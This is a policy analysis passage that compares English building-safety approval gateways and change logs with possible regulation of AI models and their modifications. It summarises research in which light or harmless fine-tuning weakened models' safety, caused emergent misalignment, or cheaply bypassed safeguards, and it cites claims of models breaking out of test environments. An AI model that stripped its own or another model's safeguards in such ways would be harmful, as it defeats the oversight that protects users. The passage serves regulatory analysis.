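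The argument for requiring approval before internal use is that a model can do harm before any customer sees it. A model that writes the company's software and works on its servers could damage them or help somebody steal the weights. Announcing the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs said that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

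But a developer has to run a model to test it, and testing is hard to separate from use. An engineer who wants to know whether a half-trained model can fix software may give it some real software to fix. A workable rule would need a more definite trigger, such as giving the model access to the company's main code or letting it work unattended for more than a few hours. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice a breach, since nothing public happens when staff start using a model. Inspectors or assessors based inside the company would therefore probably have to enforce the rule.

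Neither existing law nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act requires this kind of approval. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July bill would make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, but they would still make the decision themselves unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

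An approval point before release would be the easiest to enforce, because a release is public and the developer should have most of its test results by then. For an open-weight model, it is also the last chance to refuse approval, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If legislators wanted only one approval point for open-weight models, they should put it before release. The case is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw later.

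Another objection is that approval could take too long. If a developer released a new model every two months, the next one would be ready before a 12-week review of the last had finished. A regulator that also had to approve every update would soon be overwhelmed, but if updates needed no approval, the model in use might soon differ from the one the regulator had examined.

A regulator that approved a general-purpose model would also learn little about the products that other companies build with it. In the hospital example, a regulator could examine the original model thoroughly and rightly approve it years before the software firm trained it on letters from adult clinics. To catch that problem, someone with the power to block the finished system would have to check it before the hospital switched it on.

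## Where the building regime struggled

English law gave clients a strong reason to produce a good record, but the regulator took far too long to examine it. In the summer of 2025, the median approval time for a new high-rise was 43 weeks, against a legal limit of 12. The regulator has since cut this by more than half, and it now approves nearly every application it decides. It is much harder to tell whether the records or the buildings have improved.

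### The delays in figures

The Building Safety Regulator regularly publishes figures for gateway two, the approval a client needs before construction, and each release covers about 12 weeks. For new buildings and conversions, the August 2025 figures come from RICS, the surveyors' professional body. The later figures come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) for June, Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) for August, and the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for November.

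| Date of figures | Median approval time | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks | 39% |
| 28 June 2026 | 22 weeks | 89% |
| 1 August 2026 | 22 weeks | 91% |
| 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 95% (40 of 42) |

Work on existing buildings has a shorter legal limit and usually takes longer. These are the figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time | Decisions | Approval rate | Applications in progress |
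|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 42 | 95% | 183 |
| Remediation, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 122 | 93% | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 218 | 91% | 1,116 |

The remediation median is high partly because the regulator has been clearing very old cases. It began 2026 with 42 applications from 2024 and had five left by November. Applications submitted in 2026 have been taking 22 to 26 weeks, still about three times the limit.

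The median wait for a decision on internal refurbishment rose from 28 weeks in June to 30 in November. Over the autumn, the regulator received 470 new applications and decided 218. The number in progress grew from 952 in June to 1,116 in November, although only the June total included hospital work.

### What the figures leave out

The regulator has changed how it classifies several types of case between releases, including hospital work and "transitional" cases, which it took over from building control firms that had stopped trading. It counted some transitional cases with new buildings until spring 2026 and has listed them separately since June. It also excludes complex cases from the main median. In June, the median approval time was 32 weeks for complex new-build cases and 22 for the rest.

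The approval rate has a bigger gap. For gateway two, the regulator works it out from approvals and rejections only, so an application that it returns as invalid, or that the client withdraws, does not count. The June release gives enough detail to put these cases back. (The numbers of approvals and rejections for remediation and internal works are calculated from the published rates.)

| 12 weeks to 28 June 2026 | New buildings | Remediation | Internal works |
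|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 33 | 72 | 173 |
| Rejected | 4 | 13 | 64 |
| Invalid or withdrawn | 17 | 12 | 299 |
| Published approval rate | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Approvals as a share of all applications that left the queue | 61% | 74% | 32% |

A client can correct and resubmit an invalid application, so the last row understates how many projects eventually get approval, but it is closer to what an applicant experiences. For internal works, more applications were invalid or withdrawn than received a decision. The November summary does not give the number of invalid or withdrawn applications for gateway two, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the rise to 91% for internal works is real.

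The median also looks backwards, because it covers only cases that have finished. A rough way to estimate the wait for the whole queue is to divide the live cases by the recent pace of decisions. For new buildings in November:

183 live cases ÷ 42 decisions × 12 weeks ≈ 52 weeks

The regulator had about a year's worth of applications in its queue, while its median approval time was 20 weeks. The one-year estimate is probably too high, because invalid and withdrawn applications also leave the queue. If 17 applications left that way every 12 weeks, as in the spring, the regulator would clear the queue in about 37 weeks.

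The queue was also unusually long in November because clients had hurried to apply before 1 October, when a levy on new development began to help pay for cladding repairs. The regulator received 17 applications for higher-risk buildings in July, 34 in August, 64 in September and only 6 in October. It had warned that it would reject clearly sub-standard applications, so some of the September applications may leave the queue quickly.

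The pace of decisions is less likely to be temporary. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported 108 new-build decisions for the 12 weeks to 25 February, a rate that would clear the November queue in about 20 weeks, but more than half were old cases. Its Innovation Unit, which has handled newer applications since August 2025, made 48 of the 108 decisions. The unit made 43 in the Building Safety Regulator's figures to the end of March (2026), and the totals for all new buildings since then have been 37 and 42. The regulator has therefore been deciding about 40 newer cases every 12 weeks for most of the year. It got faster mainly by clearing old cases, and unless it can decide newer ones faster, the median may well rise again in 2027.

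### What caused the delays

The most thorough outside account of the problem is *The Building Safety Regulator* (December 2025), by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, which received 147 written submissions and heard 21 witnesses. According to the Fire Protection Association's summary, *Lords committee reports BSR inquiry findings*, the committee called the new regulator "necessary and welcome" and its delays "unacceptable". It found fault with the regulator, the industry and the supply of trained people.

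Applicants complained most about guidance. They did not know what a good application looked like, and the regulator had communicated poorly with them. *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (Parry, 2025) reports that members of the Chartered Institute of Building admitted many applications had been incomplete. They also said that the information was often in the file but case officers could not find it.

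The regulator replied that only its way of assessing compliance had changed, not the building regulations themselves. Baroness Taylor, who chaired the inquiry, repeated its examples in a June 2026 debate, recorded in Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Some applicants could not show how they had designed their buildings to avoid collapse. Others sent in computer models that showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits instead of out of them.

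Both sides have a point. Many designers had never before had to prove to an outsider, before work began, that their buildings would stand up, and they could reasonably want to know how much proof was enough. But better guidance would not have helped the applicants whose own evidence showed smoke in their fire exits. Either nobody on the project had read that evidence or nobody had understood it.

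The regulator also delayed the start of reviews by assembling a new team for every application, using specialists seconded from other organisations. Developers told the committee that different teams had made contradictory decisions on identical designs, according to HBD's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals*. If this happened often, some of the early rejections depended as much on the choice of team as on the quality of the design. The regulator accepted that the arrangement was not working.

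A national shortage of building inspectors and fire specialists lay behind this. The regulator, councils and fire services all need the same people, and many inspectors are near retirement. The government has provided £70 million to address the shortage, but until new inspectors qualify, anyone the regulator hires is likely to leave a gap elsewhere.

Minor jobs took up some of that scarce time. The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* reported that people renovating bathrooms in tall blocks had to wait for the same specialist teams that examined new towers. The Lords committee wanted the government to remove small works from the process or give them a simpler route, but the government preferred to keep them under the regulator with lighter checks. The Fire Industry Association's *Government Sets Out Next Phase of Building Safety Reforms*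 says the government has since published its response to a consultation on reclassifying such work. In autumn 2026, internal refurbishment still accounted for 54% of gateway two decisions.

In the same debate, in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Harding, another member of the committee, also blamed the founders of the regime for assuming that the industry could not be trusted and that the regulator should therefore not engage with it. Their distrust is understandable after Grenfell, but a regulator that will not discuss an application has to reject it for faults that a phone call could have fixed.

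### The repairs

The regulator answered the Lords report within a day, saying it had already made "significant changes", according to Building's *We know there’s a problem and we’re making changes*. The UK government replied formally on 11 February in its *Government response to the Committee’s report on the Building Safety Regulator* (2026). By then most of the practical fixes had begun.

The Innovation Unit brought specialists together to work on new buildings, so the regulator no longer had to find a new team for each one. For other work, the regulator began sending applications in batches to large engineering firms. It gave the biggest developers account managers, who can discuss several planned projects at once. RICS says case officers have also become more willing to hold workshops with applicants. In April 2026 the regulator started a separate plan for remediation, and on 22 June it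 published guidance on how much detail remediation applications need and where they commonly fall short.

These changes required many people. By the end of June, 152 of the regulator's own staff and 493 people from outside had worked on building control applications. Those from outside included 222 registered building inspectors, 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. Many of them were available for only part of the week.

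The regulator also plans to make more use of staged approval, in which a client has to settle the features that matter for safety first but can leave others until later. The committee thought the regulator had overcorrected for the old system's laxity by demanding too much of the design at the start.

The government also moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator became a separate body in January 2026, and its staff transferred in June, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Ministers intend to build a single regulator for the whole construction industry around it. Lord Young noted in Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025) that the House of Commons dealt with the regulations for the move in 12 minutes, one day before the Lords committee published a report with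 a chapter on the subject.

The first improvements came before the move, so it cannot explain them. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) already showed a record 272 decisions in the period to 24 November 2025, with 73% approved. The new unit, the extra staff and the closer contact with applicants are more likely causes, but the regulator introduced them at about the same time, so the published figures cannot show which mattered most.

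### Why approval rates rose

A rise in the approval rate from 39% to 95% in 15 months could mean that applicants now submit better designs, that the regulator helps them correct weak ones, or that it lets more weak ones through. Some evidence supports each explanation.

In the Fire Protection Association's survey of its members, almost a third had had an application rejected, mainly because it lacked detail. Applicants can correct that fairly quickly once they know what the regulator wants, and they have had time to learn. The regulator says well-prepared applications now go through about 50% faster than poor ones.

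The regulator approved 32% of remediation applications in November 2025 and 85% in the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026. It published its guidance on common shortfalls only six days before that period ended, so the main cause of the rise is more likely to have been help from case officers, together with the plan the regulator began in April.

Help of this kind is mostly good, since the gateway exists to make buildings safe and a case officer who spots a missing calculation can ask for it. But it makes the approval rate a poor measure of the industry's competence, because designers can leave the same calculation out of every application and still get approval after officials point it out.

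The best reason to suspect lighter scrutiny is the use of approval with requirements, which lets a client supply some documents later. Many approvals in the autumn of 2025 took this form. The practice is lawful and often sensible, but an application that would once have failed for a missing document now counts as a success on the day of approval. Its safety depends on whether anyone checks that the document arrives and that the design in it works.

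More detailed data would help to separate these explanations:

- The share of approvals that came with requirements, and how many of those requirements are overdue. A large number of overdue documents would suggest that the regulator had only postponed the problem.
- The share of applications that were valid and complete when they first arrived. If this rose, applicants really had improved.
- How often officials had to ask for more information before approving a project. If approvals rose and these requests did not fall, the help was doing much of the work.
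- The faults that inspectors found on site, grouped by the year in which the regulator approved the plans.
- A blind second review, in which a new team examined a mixed sample of applications from 2025 and 2026 without knowing the original decisions. This would be the best test of whether the standard had changed, and it would also show how often two teams disagree.

The regulator has promised to publish data on investigations and enforcement, which may supply some of this. An AI regulator would face the same question if developers began to pass its reviews more often, so it would be wise to collect such data from the start.

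### Gaps in the record itself

Delay has received most of the attention, and there is much less evidence on how good the records are. Some comes from the transitional cases, which are unfinished projects that pass to the regulator when a building control firm stops trading. The regulator had 73 of these at gateway two in June 2026 and says they are hard to progress because much of the evidence it now expects is unavailable. Some of that evidence may never have existed, because the old system did not require it. Either way, whoever must now approve the project cannot find out what the previous approver knew.

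The owners of older occupied blocks have a similar difficulty, because many previous owners kept very few records. The regulator could learn how common the gaps are from applications for building assessment certificates, but its regular releases cover building control and contain no certificate results. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) says that certification shares capacity with work on new buildings and remediation, which comes first. This is understandable, but it means that checking the records of existing homes has a lower priority than approving new ones.

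The government has been confused about what the record must contain. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that every application include a fire safety strategy by a registered fire engineer, and ministers replied that the law already required a strategy. In September 2026 the government admitted that this was wrong. Applicants must provide a lot of information about fire safety, but not a fire safety strategy. This long-standing error is embarrassing because the strategy for Grenfell Tower was unfinished.

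Even with an accurate record of a product, an owner may also be unable to judge whether it is safe. The Lords committee found that many construction products have no relevant standard and are unregulated. The inquiry wanted manufacturers to give a regulator the full testing history of each certified product, and to release on request any test results behind their claims about fire. The government consulted on reforms in 2026 but has not yet brought in the legislation.

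The lack of a compulsory format probably adds to the delay. Each client can arrange the file differently, so an examiner has to learn a new filing system with every application. This fits the builders' complaint that officials could not find documents. A standard contents page would be an easy remedy, and clients could still use whatever software they liked.

Leaseholders, who own individual flats on long leases, pay for some of these problems. The committee heard that needing approval could make small works significantly more expensive. Other leaseholders face open-ended bills while they wait for major repairs. Pamela Street, a leaseholder, told the inquiry that residents of her building "have quite simply had enough". The building was identified as needing work in 2019, and its application was then delayed.

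### Gateway three

Gateway three is the best test of whether a client has kept the record up to date during construction, because the client must show that the finished building matches the approved plans. No new building approved at gateway two has reached it yet. Peter Apps reported in Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* in October 2026 that the regulator expects the first application in April 2027.

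Apps expects this stage to be harder in practice than it should be in principle, and describes it as a test of how well organisations keep records. Leanne Beirne, an architect whom Apps interviewed, said it should mean "tying everything up neatly with a little bow", since the regulator has already reviewed the design.

Projects in existing buildings have already gone through the process, with mixed results. By the end of June 2026, the regulator had decided 124 applications for internal refurbishment. It approved 86% of them, and the median time was 16 weeks. The quickest took eight weeks, the legal limit. In the 12 weeks to 1 November, the median for approvals was 21 weeks.

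The regulator made 42 gateway three decisions in that autumn period, approving 31 applications and returning 11 as invalid for faults such as missing safety documents. These figures come from a correction it published on 11 November after finding an error in its own data. The approval rate was 74% because the regulator counted invalid applications as decisions. It leaves them out of the rate at gateway two, and by that method the gateway three rate would have been 100%.

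The 11 invalid applications are the most direct evidence so far on the quality of the records, and they are not encouraging. Each client had finished the work and wanted a certificate, but submitted a file that failed a basic completeness check, before a specialist had judged whether its contents were true. The sample is small, however, and a missing document may be only a clerical error. The gateway also worked as intended, since the invalid applications were sent back.

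Some longer delays at this stage have had better reasons. Figures from January 2026 showed that 44 projects had waited more than three months, according to Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty*. The regulator said these were older projects with "significant safety issues". If so, a quicker decision would have meant refusing them or letting people into unsafe buildings.

The number of gateway three applications will grow. In November 2026, builders were working on 24,689 homes with gateway two approval and had approval for another 24,833 that they had not started. Many of the clients for these homes got approval with help from case officers and before submitting all their documents. At gateway three they will also have to show a complete log of changes, and nobody can help them reconstruct a decision that a subcontractor made two years earlier and never wrote down.

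### Whether buildings are safer

There is no good evidence yet that the regime has made buildings safer overall, but some people who see the designs think it is helping. The Lords committee heard that it had led the industry to think harder about safe design and management. In the Fire Protection Association's survey, just over half the respondents thought the process was improving safety.

The rejected applications are better evidence. If the regulator stopped a client from building a tower whose ventilation would have filled the fire exits with smoke, and nobody would have noticed the fault later, it prevented a serious danger. It has not published a count of such cases. A regular, anonymised list of the dangerous faults found at gateway two would show the benefit of the system and teach other designers what to avoid.

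But the same process has delayed the removal of dangerous cladding. In November 2026, 292 remediation projects, covering 23,479 homes, were waiting for a decision. When a project takes the median 32 weeks, residents live with the danger for 24 weeks longer than the law intended. Baroness Taylor cited a newspaper estimate that more than 400,000 people were living in flats with fire risks, and that builders had fixed only 21% to 26% of the buildings known or thought to have unsafe cladding. The regulator is responsible for only part of this, since many owners have not applied.

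Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reports that the number of unsafe blocks awaiting work rose by 12% between January and October, and that the total under monitoring was 4,697. The backlog can grow because officials find more unsafe buildings, which is a kind of progress, so the rise is weak evidence that the danger is increasing.

On 7 December 2026 the government opened an independent review of the whole regime, led by Professor Jennifer Rubin. It will consider which buildings should count as higher-risk, how the gateways work, and whether compliance costs are proportionate to the risk, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). Anyone can send in evidence until 17 January 2027. The first findings are due by the spring and the final report by September.

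The *Building Safety Act 2022* requires such a review, by a reviewer independent of ministers, the regulator, councils and the building industry, and further reviews at least every five years. Baroness Harding had argued that a new regulator needs a review within 12 months, because the faults of this one were obvious early on. She is probably right about the delays, but an early review would have been much less useful for judging the records, and even this one may come too soon. If the first new building reaches gateway three in April 2027 and the decision takes 21 weeks, it will come at about the same time as the review's final report.

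### What carries over to AI

AI developers release products much faster than builders finish towers. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace, if a regulator took 20 weeks to review each model, Google would have about ten more ready by the first decision.

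The volume of work might be manageable. If five leading developers released models at Google's autumn pace, they would produce about 34 in 12 weeks, fewer than the 42 new-build decisions the English regulator made in its latest period. That is probably an overestimate, because Google's pace was measured over seven busy weeks. Models from one family may also share much of their training data and many of their safeguards, which an examiner could review once. But the estimate leaves out updates, fine-tuned versions and finished products, which could fill the queue as bathrooms and fire doors did in England.

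The trouble over guidance would probably be worse for AI. English applicants knew the building regulations, which had existed for decades, and were unsure only how to prove compliance. Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough to show that an advanced model is safe, so an AI regulator would have to decide this while reviewing its first applications. It could reduce the confusion by publishing a few complete sample applications, with its reasons for accepting or refusing them, before approval became compulsory.

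Finding examiners would be difficult for a similar reason. England had too few inspectors and fire engineers, but both professions were established and had qualifications, and the regulator could borrow people from councils and consultancies. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model work for the companies that would be applying. The regulator would have to manage that conflict of interest if it borrowed them, and relying on the few independent groups instead might leave too few people to check the regulator's own work.

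The cladding delays show how an approval process can hold up safety repairs. If an AI regulator put every application in one queue, a dangerous model could stay in use while the safer version waited for approval. A developer that found its model giving harmful medical advice, for example, should be able to limit or correct it at once and submit the full evidence afterwards.

AI has one advantage over buildings here, because testers can run the same saved model again later with better tests, whereas plasterboard soon hides a fire barrier from inspectors. A regulator could therefore give quick provisional approval to a model on the developer's own servers, keep testing it, and order the developer to withdraw it if the results were bad. If the regulator withdrew approval from an occupied tower, the residents would have to move out.

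## Recording and approving modifications

An approval covers one version of a building or an AI system, and people often start changing it soon afterwards. English law sorts changes to a higher-risk building into three tiers by how much they could affect safety. Under the EU's AI Act, which has no such tiers, the main question is whether a change is large enough to make the result a new product.

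### Three tiers of change to a building

Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, a controlled change is a departure from the approved plans, a change to the stages of the work, or a change to the procedures described in the approved documents. Before anyone makes a controlled change, the client must ensure that it is recorded and that every approved document it affects has a new version. The client's other duties depend on the change's tier.

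| Tier | What the client must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable | Log the change, then go ahead | Using a different product that meets the same design specification, where the plans specified only a class of product |
| Notifiable | Log the change and tell the regulator before starting | Altering the layout of a flat; changing the number or size of openings for pipes and cables; revising the change control plan |
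| Major | Log the change, apply to the regulator and wait for approval | Changing the external wall; changing the number or width of staircases; changing a design assumption in the compliance statement |

The same kind of change, such as using a different ceiling panel, can fall into any tier. If the plans specified a class of panel and the new one meets the same specification, the change is recordable. If the plans named a particular panel and the new one has the same or a better fire-reaction rating, the change is notifiable under the regulations as first made. A change to a panel with a worse rating needs approval. More of these changes seem to be recordable under the regulator's guidance, *Making changes to a higher-risk building project* (2025), so it is safer for a contractor in doubt to notify.

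After notifying the regulator, the client can proceed without waiting for a reply. If the regulator asks for more information, the client must supply it within ten working days, but work can continue in the meantime. Work must stop if the regulator decides the change is major.

The regulator has six weeks to decide on a major change, unless the applicant agrees to longer. If the change affects fire safety plans, the regulator must normally consult the fire service first. It can refuse the change for the same kinds of fault as at gateway two, or approve it with requirements. Only the work related to the change has to stop. A client can put related changes into one application, but if the client bundles unrelated changes and the regulator rejects one, it rejects them all.

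The regulator far exceeded the legal time limit at gateway two, so a builder would be unwise to count on six weeks. In *All change*, Davies expected the delays to discourage most major changes and probably to end "design and build" contracts, under which the contractor completes much of the design during construction, for these buildings. These effects would be a considerable benefit if they made people finish the design first.

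The rules also affect how clients write their plans. Lawyers quoted in Construction Management's *Building safety* warn that very prescriptive plans may lead to many controlled changes, while plans with too little detail may not get approval.

### What goes in the log

The principal contractor keeps the change control log. Each change needs seven entries, shown here with an invented example.

| Entry | Example |
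|---|---|
| Name of the person recording the change | The site's design manager |
| Description | Move the bathroom wall in flat 42 by 30 centimetres |
| Reasons | The waste pipe does not fit |
| Tier | Notifiable |
| Names and occupations of any advisers, with a summary of their advice | A fire engineer, who saw no effect on the escape route |
| Approved documents affected, with confirmation that revised versions exist | Sixth-floor plan, revised |
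| Explanation of how the work and the project's procedures will still comply | The wall keeps its fire rating, and the new pipe opening has a fire seal |

The entry on advice may be the most useful to an investigator. When a client notifies the regulator or applies for approval, the guidance requires it to report all the advice it sought, including any that opposed the proposal. A client can still avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for any, but the log will then show that it consulted nobody.

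The log's main weakness is that the contractor chooses the tier for each change. The regulator can correct the tier of a major change submitted as a notification, but if the contractor wrongly logs one as recordable, the regulator may not find out until gateway three, when it receives the whole log. To limit this risk on a particular project, the regulator can specify in advance that certain types of change are notifiable or major.

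### How an AI system changes after release

Many changes to an AI system leave the model file and its hash unchanged, whereas changing a wall in a building means changing something physical.

| Change | Are the weights different? | Would a hash of the recorded model file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, in effect | Usually, but some methods store the changes in a small separate file |
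| Edited system instructions | No | No |
| New tool or data source | No | No |
| Altered filter | No | No |
| Supplier's unannounced update to a hosted model | Yes | No, because the customer never had the file |
| New use | No | No |

Changes to an AI system's instructions can greatly affect its behaviour. In May 2025, after its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the developer xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

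*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a system's configuration as its code, its data, the definitions used to process that data, the model weights, the prompts and the computing environment. To reproduce how the system behaved on a past date, an investigator needs the right version of all six. Even that may not explain a decline in performance, because the world around the system can also change. For example, if family doctors adopted a new referral form, the hospital's letter sorter might get worse even though its configuration had not changed.

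How people work with the system can change too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lists changes to human oversight alongside changes to the model, the wider system and its safeguards. When the hospital's booking clerks stopped reading routine letters on busy days, they removed a safety check, and no software log would have recorded the change.

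An unannounced update is the hardest change to log because the customer does not know it has happened. To detect one, the hospital could run the same set of old letters through the system every night. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so a single changed result would mean little, but a sudden shift across many letters would be a good reason to call the supplier.

### Whether small changes alter safety

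Experiments on several kinds of model have found that fine-tuning can affect more than the task it was meant to improve, even when the training data looks harmless, so a short note in the log may not be enough.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on school mathematics problems, on labelling sentences as positive or negative, and on computer code. None of this material was harmful, yet the models then complied with harmful requests more often. The problem grew worse when the researchers mixed in some harmful examples. *SafeTune* (2026) also found that its fine-tuned models refused less often than the original models, though it warns that some of its patterns may shift with longer or more extensive training.

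*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. In one of those studies, from 2024, He and colleagues picked 100 examples that resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. After training on them, a Llama 2 chat model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on examples chosen at random. An ordinary dataset is therefore likely to do less damage than the worst 100 examples in it, but a person reading those examples might see nothing wrong with them.

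The effects of fine-tuning can also spread to unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples explained that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security. A record that listed the code without the accompanying requests would not have shown the difference between the two datasets.

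The closest evidence for the hospital comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which compared models adapted for medicine with their counterparts. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on model size. A buyer therefore should not assume that training on medical questions makes a model safer in a hospital.

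Ordinary quality checks may not catch a loss of safety after a modification. *SPQR* (2025) found that after fine-tuning for harmless purposes, image-generating models often followed instructions and produced pictures as well as before, but their harmful behaviour returned. A firm that checked only picture quality and instruction-following would have approved many of these changes.

Later training can partly repair harm from earlier training, which is one reason to log changes in order. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that described a skydiving scene when shown an unrelated picture. An automated judge scored the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This is a single example, not an average, but it shows why the most recent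 change may be a poor guide to a model's history.

These experiments don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Many used small open-weight models, and researchers have reasons to pick interesting cases. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for instance, started with about 2,700 models derived from four small ones and kept 14 for evaluation, favouring well-documented models and deliberately including unsafe ones. Most of the tests also concern harmful requests, which the hospital's letter sorter would not receive. But training the sorter on one task can still change its behaviour on another, and the developer will probably not notice unless it tests for this.

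A single test may not be enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the fine-tuning, answer generation and evaluation, and trying different settings, because the results vary. An AI change log should therefore have an eighth entry for test results before and after the change, the test conditions and the number of runs.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

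The AI Act's main rule on changes covers substantial modifications to high-risk systems. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, these are changes after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, including those towards customers.

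CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company carrying out a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

The boundary between substantial and other modifications is still unclear. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that bought a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also used it to decide internal promotions, with performance reviews as new data and an added tool for analysing videos, the change would probably be substantial. But the retailer might only retrain it on the past year's applications, use it for every advertised job, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, but it is unclear whether they would count as substantial.

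One proposal is to classify changes by technique. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg would count edited system instructions and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning or training on human feedback as substantial. This rule is easy to apply, but it fits badly with the evidence that very light fine-tuning can weaken safety. It also gives companies a reason to choose techniques that count as insubstantial. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a deployer might adjust a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning to argue that the change was not substantial, even if the effect was the same.

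The exemption for planned changes makes sense for systems that are updated constantly. A provider can describe future changes in its technical documentation, assess them in advance and make them without a new assessment, as long as they stay within the limits it set. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. The building regulator can reject a plan that leaves too much open, but for most high-risk uses of AI, nobody outside the provider has to approve its list of planned changes.

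Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in others that depend on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under an agreed plan, which improves it for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them. The first system's log would show no problem, so the supplier would also need a list of the systems that use its output, which only the hospital may have.

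The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that under the July 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules cover systems in service before the new deadlines only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The firm considers the position of public authorities unclear. This limit spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but it also gives them a reason to keep an outdated system running or to describe a large change as a small one. Mayer Brown's summary mentions no change to the definition of substantial modification.

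### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A different test applies to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies such a model in principle becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

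The rule applies only to other companies that modify the model. Later changes by the original provider do not create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

Engineers often estimate training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), with a simple formula:

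training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

Parameters are the model's weights. Suppose the base model in the hospital example has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The software firm fine-tunes it on 200,000 letters of about 500 tokens each, going through them three times. In the last row of the table, somebody fine-tunes the same model to weaken its safeguards, going through 100 examples of that length five times.

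| | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| The firm's letters | 300 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| 100 examples | 250,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000002% |

The firm would need more than three billion letters to reach the threshold. The 100 examples are below it by a factor of about 20 million, but they could do more harm than the letters. Such attacks are cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples written for the purpose, for less than $0.20. Deleting a filter or a line of instructions uses no training compute.

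If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The threshold for other models is much lower than the one in the table, but still about 260 times the compute the firm used.

A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the high threshold is meant to exempt most companies that fine-tune models, and that the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold now, but expects more to do so as companies use more computing power to modify models.

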